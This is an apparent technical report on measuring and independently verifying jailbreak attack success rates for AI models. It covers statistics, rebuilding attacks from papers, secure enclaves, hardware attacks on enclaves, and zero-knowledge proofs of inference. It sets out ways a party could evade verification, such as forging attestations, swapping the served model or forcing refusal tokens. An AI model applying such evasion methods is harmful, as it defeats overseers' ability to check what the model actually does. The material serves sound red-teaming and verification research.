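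Erdem's data also contain two errors that looked like model behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 61 runs and lost its other 39 when Anthropic's servers were overloaded, but an early draft of the study classed those interruptions as refusals. Excluding them would raise the success rate from 61% to 100%. Erdem also found that Claude had run at temperature 1.0 while the other models ran at 0.3, because the software never sent the temperature setting. Two parties who found such a gap between their results could easily have blamed chance or each other, since the real cause was visible only in the full logs.

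### Where the variation comes from

Several sources of variation affect an attack success rate, and more runs reduce only some of them.

| Source | How to measure it | What reduces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The target's sampling | Sample answers repeatedly from a restored conversation | More runs per goal |
| The attacker's sampling | Repeat the attack with new attacker seeds | More runs per goal |
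| Judge error | Judge stored replies again and compare with human verdicts | A better judge |
| The choice of goals | Draw several samples from the committed pool | More goals |
| Retraining the attacker | Train several attackers from one recipe | Committing to the trained weights |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the effect of sampling from the effect of choosing the questions. Applied to red-teaming, each goal has its own probability *x* of success, and a single attempt at it varies around *x* with variance *σ²*. If the tester draws *n* goals at random and attempts each one *K* times, the variance of the overall rate is:

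*(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n*

*E[σ²]* is the average of *σ²* over the goals. In Miller's example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so *Var(x)* is 1/12 and *E[σ²]* is 1/6. With 200 goals, the standard error (the typical size of the error) is then 3.5 percentage points for one attempt per goal and 2.5 for four. More attempts per goal cannot reduce it below 2.0 points, because the goals themselves are a sample.

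That lower limit matters only if the parties want to know how the target handles requests like these in general. If the second party only wants to check the tester's number, both use the same committed goals, so the choice of goals cancels out of the comparison. The parties should say which question they are asking, because checking the number takes far fewer goals.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise, because this changes what the test measures. If a test depends on a single yes-or-no token, and the probability of failure is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions, the average failure rate is 67%. At temperature zero, questions with a probability above one half always fail and the rest never do, so the rate becomes 75%. The variation between questions also increases about fivefold, and repeated attempts can't average that out.

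Judge error can make two equally vulnerable targets appear to differ. Suppose two versions of the target both give away secrets on 30% of goals, and the judge recognises 90% of these failures. The judge also wrongly counts 5% of the first version's safe conversations as failures, but 15% of the second version's, perhaps because the second writes longer and more helpful refusals. The measured rates are then 30.5% and 37.5%. Running 20,000 goals would not remove this difference, and would make the parties more confident in the wrong conclusion. They can estimate the judge's error by having people from both sides read the same random sample of conversations without knowing which run each came from.

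Retraining is harder to assess. Tava's three attackers were trained with the same recipe, but each had its own random seed, panel of 96 training behaviours, attack samples and copy of the defender. At the end of training, they succeeded on the first try for 19, 15 and 21 of 26 test behaviours (73%, 58% and 81%). Even if the attackers were equally good, chance would produce a spread this large about 18% of the time.

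Sampling noise was visible when Tava drew a second set of attacks from each finished attacker. The first attacker's success rate rose from 73% in the first set to 85% in the second, even though the sets shared many texts. Still, the three attackers had clearly become different. At the last update, framing the request as a hypothetical accounted for 79% of one attacker's successes and 32% of another's.

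In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), two training runs had identical settings through the second iteration but by then already differed by 0.16 on a measure of attack variety, where 1 means as varied as before training. Because each setting was run only once, any later difference between the two could also be partly noise. If the tester's attacker learns during the test, a re-run from the committed starting weights includes this run-to-run variation too, so the parties can expect more disagreement than the formulas for a fixed attacker predict.

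### Checking that both rates measure the same thing

Before the parties compare two attack success rates, they have to check that both measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens the problem to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. That comparison would be invalid however many patients took part, and the paper finds similar mismatches in well-known studies of attacks on language models.

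The number of attempts per goal is the easiest mismatch to miss. If an attack works 10% of the time on every goal, and the tester counts a goal as a success when any of ten attempts works, the reported rate is:

*1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 65%*

Tava's results show the same effect. The three attackers' first-try success rates ranged from 58% to 81%, but with eight tries per behaviour all three reached 100%. Before training, two of them had a first-try success rate of zero but succeeded within eight tries on 23% and 19% of behaviours.

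A second party can't convert a success rate for one attempt into a rate for ten unless it knows how the successes are distributed across goals. If an attack works 10% of the time on every goal, the rate for ten attempts is about 65%. If it works 20% of the time on half the goals and never on the rest, the average for one attempt is still 10%, but the rate for ten is only about 45%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising the temperature left the average success rate on 100 harmful prompts mostly flat, except at the highest settings, but considerably changed the probabilities for individual prompts. The tester should therefore publish the number of attempts and successes for every goal, along with the overall rate.

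The measured success rate also depends on who picks the best attempt. A tester could have the judge score all ten answers and count the highest score, or have a separate model choose one answer for the judge to score. The first method gives the judge ten chances to mistake a safe answer for a successful attack. If the judge makes this mistake on 5% of safe answers and its errors are independent, ten safe answers would produce at least one false success about 40% of the time.

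Changing the success criterion can change an attack success rate more than repeating the run does. Under a looser rule, Shen and colleagues' three runs scored 100%, 97.6% and 97.6%, which is 19 to 33 percentage points higher than under the stricter rule. One paper that Saban examined reported a headline rate of 58.3%, but this counted an attack as successful once the agent began to follow a malicious instruction. The attack achieved its full aim in at most 17% of cases on any model.

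### Agreeing on a tolerance

If the parties re-run the test and accept the original result whenever the two success rates don't differ significantly, collecting less data makes acceptance more likely. For example, with ten goals in each run, rates of 30% and 60% are not significantly different.

A better rule requires evidence that the two success rates are close. Before the test, the parties agree on a tolerance, say ten percentage points, and accept the result only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within it. With 200 goals, one run per goal and a true rate of 30%, that interval extends about 7.5 points either side of the observed difference. The two observed rates would have to be within 2.5 points of each other, which would happen only about 40% of the time even if both parties were honest. If each party runs the 200 goals three times, the interval shrinks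 to about 4.4 points either side and honest parties pass about 97% of the time. That takes 1.8 million target tokens per party.

The tolerance should depend on what the result is for. If a licence requires a success rate below 50%, results of 28% and 36% both meet it. If the limit is 30%, the parties need a much narrower tolerance or a rule for borderline results. They also have to fix the number of runs in advance, because a tester who can keep trying seeds can find a run that matches almost any reported rate.

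Pairing the results by goal often sharpens the comparison at no cost. Suppose *b* goals succeeded only in the first party's run and *c* only in the second's. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is:

*√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n*

*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) is a good example from a different field. AI agents tried to reproduce 100 known software flaws and succeeded on 56% in one run and 52% in an identical second run. Eleven cases succeeded only in the first run and seven only in the second. Pairing the results by case gives a standard error of 4.2 points for the difference between the two rates. Treating the runs as unrelated gives 7.0 points, because it ignores that 82 cases had the same outcome in both runs.

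Pairing results by goal helps when some goals are reliably easy and others reliably hard. It would barely have helped in Dou and Yang's comparison of two red-teaming frameworks, where 22 of 200 goals succeeded only under one framework and 15 only under the other. Only three goals failed under both, about as many as we would expect if the frameworks' failures were unrelated, so the standard error is 3.0 points with pairing and 3.1 without. The observed difference of 3.5 points is compatible with a true difference of about −2 to +9 points.

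The parties should expect some individual goals to flip between success and failure. In *WatchPoint* (2026), which tested coding agents at temperature zero, 11.5% of 980 tasks flipped between two equivalent first attempts. At that rate, 23 of the 200 goals would flip. It is reasonable to look for patterns among the flips, but each further comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. If the parties compare 20 categories of goals at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to differ when nothing has changed. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, corrects for this across every comparison made, including any the user leaves out of the report.

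Similar goals provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Suppose the 200 goals are really 40 requests in five wordings each, and results for two wordings of the same request have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large, so the test is only as informative as one with 67 unrelated goals. Miller found a larger effect in a reading test with many questions per passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to losing nearly nine-tenths of the questions.

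If three or more states run the same test, they can analyse all the results together instead of two at a time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired calculation to do this. It also describes a model that estimates how much related questions overlap, though the simplest version assumes the same overlap in every group. Forty requests, each in five near-identical wordings, would fit that assumption better than a mixture of close and distant variants.

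### What 200 goals can support

To find out whether two rates really differ, each party needs roughly this many independent conversations:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²*

With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each party needs about 385 conversations to tell a 50% attack success rate from 60%. That is about 1.2 million target tokens in the running example. Telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560 conversations per party.

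| Use of 200 independent goals, one conversation each | What the result supports |
| --- | --- |
| Estimating a rate of 30% | A 95% interval of about 24% to 37% |
| Comparing two honest runs at 30% | A difference of up to 9 points is unsurprising |
| Detecting a change from 50% | An 80% chance only if the rate moves by about 14 points |
| Detecting a change from 50% to 60% | A chance of about 52% |
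| Finding no failures at all | A failure rate below about 1.8% for this attacker and budget |

Testing 200 goals is enough to distinguish a target on which the attack usually fails from one on which it usually succeeds. But a second party that used them to check whether an update had lowered the attack's success rate by ten points would miss the improvement almost half the time. Running each goal twice would give 400 conversations, which is enough to answer a question about these 200 goals but gives less information about requests in general than 400 different goals would.

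### When somebody rebuilds the attack from its description

All these calculations assume the second party has the tester's attacker. If the tester won't open its commitment and only describes the method, the second party has to build its own version.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn papers about attacks into working code, and tested 30 of the attacks under settings as close as possible to the originals. On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but this was because differences in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it, and the typical gap was 5.7 points.

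Some of that gap is chance. If each rate came from 100 prompts and was around 85%, two runs of identical code would differ by about four points on average.

A one-sided repair rule also helped bring the average close to zero. When a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short of the published rate, another AI agent tried to repair it, but attacks that exceeded the published rate got no similar check. For the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, the repairs reduced the mean shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Without the repairs, the overall average would have been about 1.5 points below the published rates. The rule is sensible for building a collection of working attacks, but in a dispute, a second party that debugged only the results that fell short would push its own estimate towards the tester's.

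For five attacks, Fang and colleagues compared versions built from the paper alone with versions built from the paper and its original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, so neither matched the 77.0% average reported in the papers. The largest gain from having the code, 48.6 points, was for an attack that holds a conversation over several turns, as the attacker in the running example does. Papers tend to leave out details such as retry rules and exact prompt formats, which matter more in a complicated attack.

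The tools used to rebuild an attack can matter just as much. When the team changed the model that reads the paper and plans the code, the success rate of the same multi-turn attack fell from 100% to 46%. With no planning step, the rate was 94%. A second party that got 46% might reasonably have accused the original researchers of exaggerating.

Saban's audit is a more extreme case. Saban wrote new versions of techniques from four papers, one of which had reported 98% success against GPT-4o, and none of the 40 attempts worked on newer models. Zero successes in 40 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8%. In 12 of those attempts, though, the agent didn't meet the study's standard for completing its ordinary task, so the attack's failure doesn't show that the agent can resist it. The other 28 attempts are compatible with a rate of up to about 12%.

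Even that is far below 98%. Saban's explanation is that the original attacks depended on odd wording found by automated training, which a person working from a description wouldn't reproduce. This is plausible, but the targets had also changed. In Anthropic's own tests, the success rate of attacks through web pages fell from 49.4% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.3% on Sonnet 4.6, so a newer model alone could account for most of the drop. Running the original wording on the new models, or the hand-written versions on the old ones, would separate the two explanations. Neither test is possible for four of the six papers in the audit, because the wording is unpublished and the targets have been retired.

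## Running the test when neither side will hand over its model

Repeating the test properly requires the attacker's weights, and checking the recorded replies by teacher forcing requires the target's. Neither side will hand over its model, and a cryptographic commitment to a model's weights isn't enough to run it.

The parties can instead load both models into a machine that neither can look inside, or each can prove mathematically that its committed model wrote its half of the conversation. The sealed machine is usable now, at least for small models, but both sides have to trust the companies that made its chips. Proofs don't require that trust, and the computation they need fell sharply in 2026, but they cover less of the test.

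### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected computing environment whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when it stops. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two parties with secrets can share one. In the running example, it would work like this:

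1. The tester and the owner agree on all the software that will run, from the operating system to the test program, and each builds it from source code. If the build is reproducible, both get the same files, bit for bit, and therefore the same hashes.
2. One side rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. Each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control. The enclave also creates a fresh pair of encryption keys.
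3. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, the enclave's public key and a random number that the party requesting the report has just chosen. This signed report is the attestation, and the random number shows that it is new.
4. Each side checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the hashes with its own. Only if everything matches does it send its model, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it.
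5. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed outputs and shuts down.

The signature is credible because the maker burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives its signing key from them. On NVIDIA's Blackwell systems, the protection also covers the GPUs. Each GPU produces its own attestation report and encrypts its links to the processor and to other GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

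An attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the agreed operating system allowed remote logins, an administrator could change the code after the chip had signed the report. Both sides therefore have to read the code they approve, which is a problem if the owner's code for running its model is also secret. Trask and colleagues suggest that the owner black out the sensitive parts. A tool would then check that the hidden code calls only approved functions, such as one that adds two arrays, and that none of these can send data out of the enclave.

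### The Gemini pilot

Trask and colleagues used this approach to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, on prompts that Google was not supposed to see. The prompts came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The model processed them inside an enclave with one NVIDIA H100 in Google's cloud. Staff at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and graded them.

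Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test, close to the running example, with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

The paper describes the arrangement and gives no safety scores for the model. It reports a computing overhead of less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post, not from a measurement. The main delays came from legal agreements and code review.

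The pilot also fell short of its own design in ways that would matter in a dispute. AVERI couldn't inspect everything, because replacing all of Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system bit for bit, because the build uses private signing keys. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI was relying partly on the company it was testing. AVERI accepted this, but a state that suspected the model's owner of cheating probably wouldn't.

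A smaller trial in 2024 had shown that the basic idea worked. It involved the UK's AI safety institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, the nonprofit whose PySyft software both projects used. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once everything was in the enclave. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the questions came from a public biology dataset, so neither was secret. Anthropic could also read the institute's evaluation code, which would have revealed most of an adaptive attacker, since such an attacker consists largely of code and prompts.

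### What an adaptive attacker would add

Both pilots used fixed prompts in the enclave rather than an adaptive attacker. Trask and colleagues believe their pilot was the first to protect both one organisation's frontier-class model and another's closed benchmark, so an earlier adaptive test is unlikely.

In the running example, the attacker, target and judge would all run inside one enclave with no network connection. The enclave would hash each upload, compare it with the published commitment, derive the joint seed and run the 200 conversations. Only a few outputs would need to leave the enclave.

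| Output | Who receives it | What it is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success or failure on each goal | Both sides | The attack success rate |
| Hashes of the attacker, target, judge and settings | Both sides | Comparison with the commitments |
| Counts of errors, timeouts and cut-off replies | Both sides | Finding faults without reading the messages |
| A hash of the transcript, signed by the enclave | Both sides | Detecting any later change |
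| The encrypted transcript | Both sides, without the key | Settling a dispute |

Each goal's result is a single bit, so all 200 results fit in 25 bytes, far too few to leak a model. The transcript is harder to handle. The enclave loses its memory key when it shuts down, so it must first encrypt the transcript with a separate key. The parties can split that key among trustees, as they can with the values behind the joint seed, so that neither side can block an investigation. The trustees could decrypt a random sample of conversations to check the judge, or only the ones in dispute.

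The error counts matter because nobody can read the logs of a run inside an enclave. Erdem found a missing temperature setting and a server overload only by reading full records, and inside an enclave both would have appeared as an odd success rate. The parties should rehearse with stand-in models whose conversations everyone can read. Trask and colleagues already allow for mock versions so that each side can develop its code.

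Model size is another obstacle. The pilot's H100 had 80 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bits per parameter, an attacker and a judge with 14 billion parameters each take up 28 gigabytes apiece, which leaves room for a target of at most 12 billion parameters. A target with a trillion parameters would need at least 25 such GPUs for its weights alone. Trask and colleagues list clusters of that kind as future work. The owner's filters, tools and databases also have to move inside with the target.

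Whoever starts the enclave can also switch it off. The host shouldn't be able to see how the test is going, but it might get some idea from the running time, since conversations that end in early success are shorter. The parties can treat an unexplained shutdown like a missed deadline, so the side responsible loses.

In return, the second party could repeat the run without either side opening its commitment. With the same uploads, seeds, GPU type, software and batch sizes, a second enclave should produce the same 2,000 replies, and a third state could confirm this by comparing the two transcript hashes. Timestamps have to go in a separate log, or the hashes would differ every time. Each new enclave also needs a fresh upload from both sides, so the tester can't secretly repeat the official test until it likes the result.

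All this applies only to the model in the enclave, and the owner might still serve its customers a different one. Beers and Toner mention that later versions could protect against such a swap. Attestation on the production servers would help, but only if outsiders can check it. Google's Private AI Compute service verifies its servers against "internal reference values", according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

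### When one side doesn't trust the chip maker

Trask and colleagues say that an enclave still requires trust, because its guarantees hold only if the computer's operator and the chip maker don't collude. That is a reasonable assumption for two companies renting a machine from a third, but much less so for two states, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which supply the processors and GPUs used for this, are all American.

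A dishonest chipmaker could issue a genuine certificate for a fake chip. The machine would then attest to the agreed software while running something else and copying everything the parties uploaded. The victim would see a valid signature and matching hashes. A Chinese model owner facing an American tester would have to trust that no US agency could compel or infiltrate the chipmaker, and an American owner would have the same worry about a Chinese chip.

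Some attacks work without collusion. In 2025, researchers disclosed two, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which someone with access to the machine adds a device between its memory and the rest of the computer to extract secrets. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to the way current chips encrypt memory and concludes that a fix requires new hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors. Anyone with such a secret can forge attestations for the chip it came from.

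Chip makers don't promise protection against all of this. NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its H100 guarantees, according to noze, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, also leaves them outside its threat model. *TEE Anchor* notes that these attacks are harder to carry out on machines in guarded data centres. But if the owner runs the data centre, the guards work for the party the tester is worried about.

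One option is to run the test at a site that both sides control, where they could install and guard the machine together, then inspect or destroy it afterward. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes such a facility, where confidential data never leaves the building, even encrypted. The design uses existing AI hardware and doesn't require chips that both sides trust. Fast but untrusted machines do the heavy computing, while small, simple devices handle the security-critical steps. Physical security has to come first because the design doesn't rely on seals or signing keys alone. An ordinary enclave would also have to show that it was running in the agreed building, a problem that *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses.

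The parties could also run the test on hardware from two makers in different countries and accept only matching results. This makes cheating harder but leaks more likely, because each machine holds both parties' secrets. If each maker independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, there is a 1% chance that both are, which forging a result requires, and a 19% chance that at least one is, which is enough to steal a model. Different chips also round differently, so the transcripts would soon diverge even without cheating. The second machine would have to check the first machine's tokens by teacher forcing instead of generating its own.

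Cryptography can split the models between machines so that no single machine ever holds a complete secret. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that this adds significant overhead, much of it from communication between the machines.

### Proving a reply without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For one reply, the owner would prove this:

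*There are weights W that match the commitment C, and F(W, x, s) = y*

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *s* is the seed, *y* is the reply and *F* is the exact procedure for running the model. The tester learns that the committed model produced the reply, but nothing else about *W*.

This is feasible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Suppose the owner claims that multiplying matrices *M* and *N* gives *P*. The checker picks a random column of numbers *v* and compares *M(Nv)* with *Pv*. The two are equal if *P* is right and almost certainly differ if any entry is wrong. For matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, computing *P* takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check takes about 50 million.

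Modern proofs extend this idea so that the checker needs only commitments to the matrices. The random numbers come from a hash of those commitments, so the owner can't choose the matrix entries to suit the check, and anyone can check the same proof.

Proofs of this kind need exact arithmetic because their equations must hold exactly. Ordinary language models use floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on the batch size and the chip, so *F* has no single correct output. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) replaces every rounding, sampling and stopping decision with a rule about whole numbers that allows exactly one result.

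The proof represents whole numbers by their remainders after division by a prime, so a cheating owner could substitute one number for another with the same remainder. If the prime were 23, for example, the owner could replace 2 with 25. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and checks that no value gets large enough for this to happen.

Riasi, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved floating-point calculations directly in *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision*, but evaluated their system on small datasets such as images of handwritten digits. Solberg points out that doing this for a large language model would first require fixing the order of every sum, which ordinary kernels don't do.

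Converting the target to integer arithmetic makes its results exact but also changes the model slightly. On ordinary text, Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most probable token as the BF16 original at 86.3% of positions. Benchmark scores change little. Qwen3-32B's score on GSM8K maths problems fell from 93.9% to 92.2%, but 527 of the integer version's 1,319 answers began in a conversational, step-by-step style, compared with 92 of the original's. Such a change could matter more in red-teaming than in maths, because a reply's opening words can determine whether the rest is a refusal. Solberg's benchmarks don't measure refusals. The owner would have to use the integer version throughout the test, and the parties would need a separate comparison to show that the ordinary version fails about as often.

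### What a proof costs now

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that the 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. It also compares later systems. Proving took between about ten and 1,000 times as long as running the model in those whose developers gave a baseline.

In November 2026, Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released FlashProve, a proof system that works on a model with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. According to Constantin's *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), the only earlier proof system for this model needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve needs about nine seconds,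 which is more than 5,000 times faster, though the two may have used different hardware.

The table compares FlashProve with Sable, which came out the same month. Most of the FlashProve figures are from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and the rest of the table is from Solberg.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token | Qwen2.5-32B, which uses all 32 billion |
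| Length of text | 1,024 tokens | Up to 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Computing cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Checks sampling from a seed | No | Yes |

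Neither system yet has everything the running example needs. If the attacker's messages are as long as the replies, each turn adds 600 tokens, so the conversation exceeds 1,024 tokens in the second turn. FlashProve's default proof covers only one token, the most probable one after the given text. An optional setting covers a whole reply, but by a looser standard. It doesn't check random sampling, so at ordinary temperatures an owner could draw several replies and return the most cautious. A reply the owner had cut short would also pass as a complete one. The one-token proof could still be useful at temperature zero, because a forged refusal is most likely to be detectable at its first word.

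Sable checks the sampling and the stopping point, but its proofs leak information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a closed model completely. One run of the test needs 2,000 proofs, one for each reply, so repeating it with 20 seeds would need 40,000.

The cost would be modest for a model whose owner doesn't mind revealing it. The ten proofs for one goal cover conversations of 600 to 6,000 tokens, in steps of 600, for a total of 33,000 tokens. For 200 goals that makes 6.6 million tokens, which would take Sable about 41 hours on one GPU and cost roughly $100 at Solberg's prices. A target that used 100 billion parameters per token would take about three times as long.

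The owner could also run the whole test on the integer model and prove only the replies that somebody disputes. With 32 requests at a time, Solberg's software still generated tokens at 79% of the speed of an ordinary 8-bit version. Proving the last reply in each of 60 successful attacks would take a little over two hours.

noze describes another system, from the startup Attestable, that proved 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model with 16,000 tokens of text. Its proofs are under 8 MiB. But as of August 12, 2026, the company hadn't named its proof method, so outsiders couldn't judge how hard a false proof would be to make.

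Any of these systems could have software errors. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify FlashProve's protocol, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. A tester relying on a proof in a treaty dispute would want its own engineers to write a second checker.

Proofs also hide less than an enclave does. The owner's server has to read each attack message to answer it, so the tester can't keep its test questions secret from the owner. Filters and tools need their own proofs, or the owner could attribute an unwelcome refusal to a filter that nobody can check. The tester can likewise prove that its committed attacker wrote each message in response to the signed replies.

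Proofs are better than enclaves at linking the test to the product. Constantin reports that Anthropic expects outside evaluators to use proofs to confirm that they are testing the model being served. A second party could open an ordinary customer account, ask for proofs, and check whether they match the commitment from the test. FlashProve and Sable also use hash functions, so a breakthrough in factoring or discrete logarithms wouldn't undermine old proofs.

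### Proofs that check only part of the work

A full proof takes much more computation than running the model because it covers every step of the calculation. Baser and colleagues check only the layers that matter most to the output. For LLaMA2, this added 0.97% to the server's time, and the client's check took 0.12% of the time needed to run the model. But their design assumes that a trusted party has published the model, so it wouldn't work for the target in the running example. It would suit a tester whose attacker is an open model.

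FlashProve-Next, which Song developed independently of Anthropic, works with closed models. The server runs its ordinary floating-point software and saves the intermediate values, and the proof covers a random sample of them. Each sampled step starts from the server's own saved inputs, so rounding differences can't build up and the check can allow for them. Song argues that this method also closes a leak in integer proofs. An ordinary model and its integer version sometimes disagree, and when they do, an honest provider can't offer a proof. Whether a proof appears depends on hidden values inside the model, so someone who sent enough requests could learn about those values from the pattern.

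The default setting takes 315 samples and allows almost half of a reply's tokens to violate the sampling rule. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

If the owner forces the first two words of a ten-word refusal and the real model writes the rest, only about a fifth of the reply breaks the rule, and the default check would accept it. An owner who wants to show that its replies are genuine would do better to produce full proofs of the 60 decisive replies than partial proofs of all 2,000.
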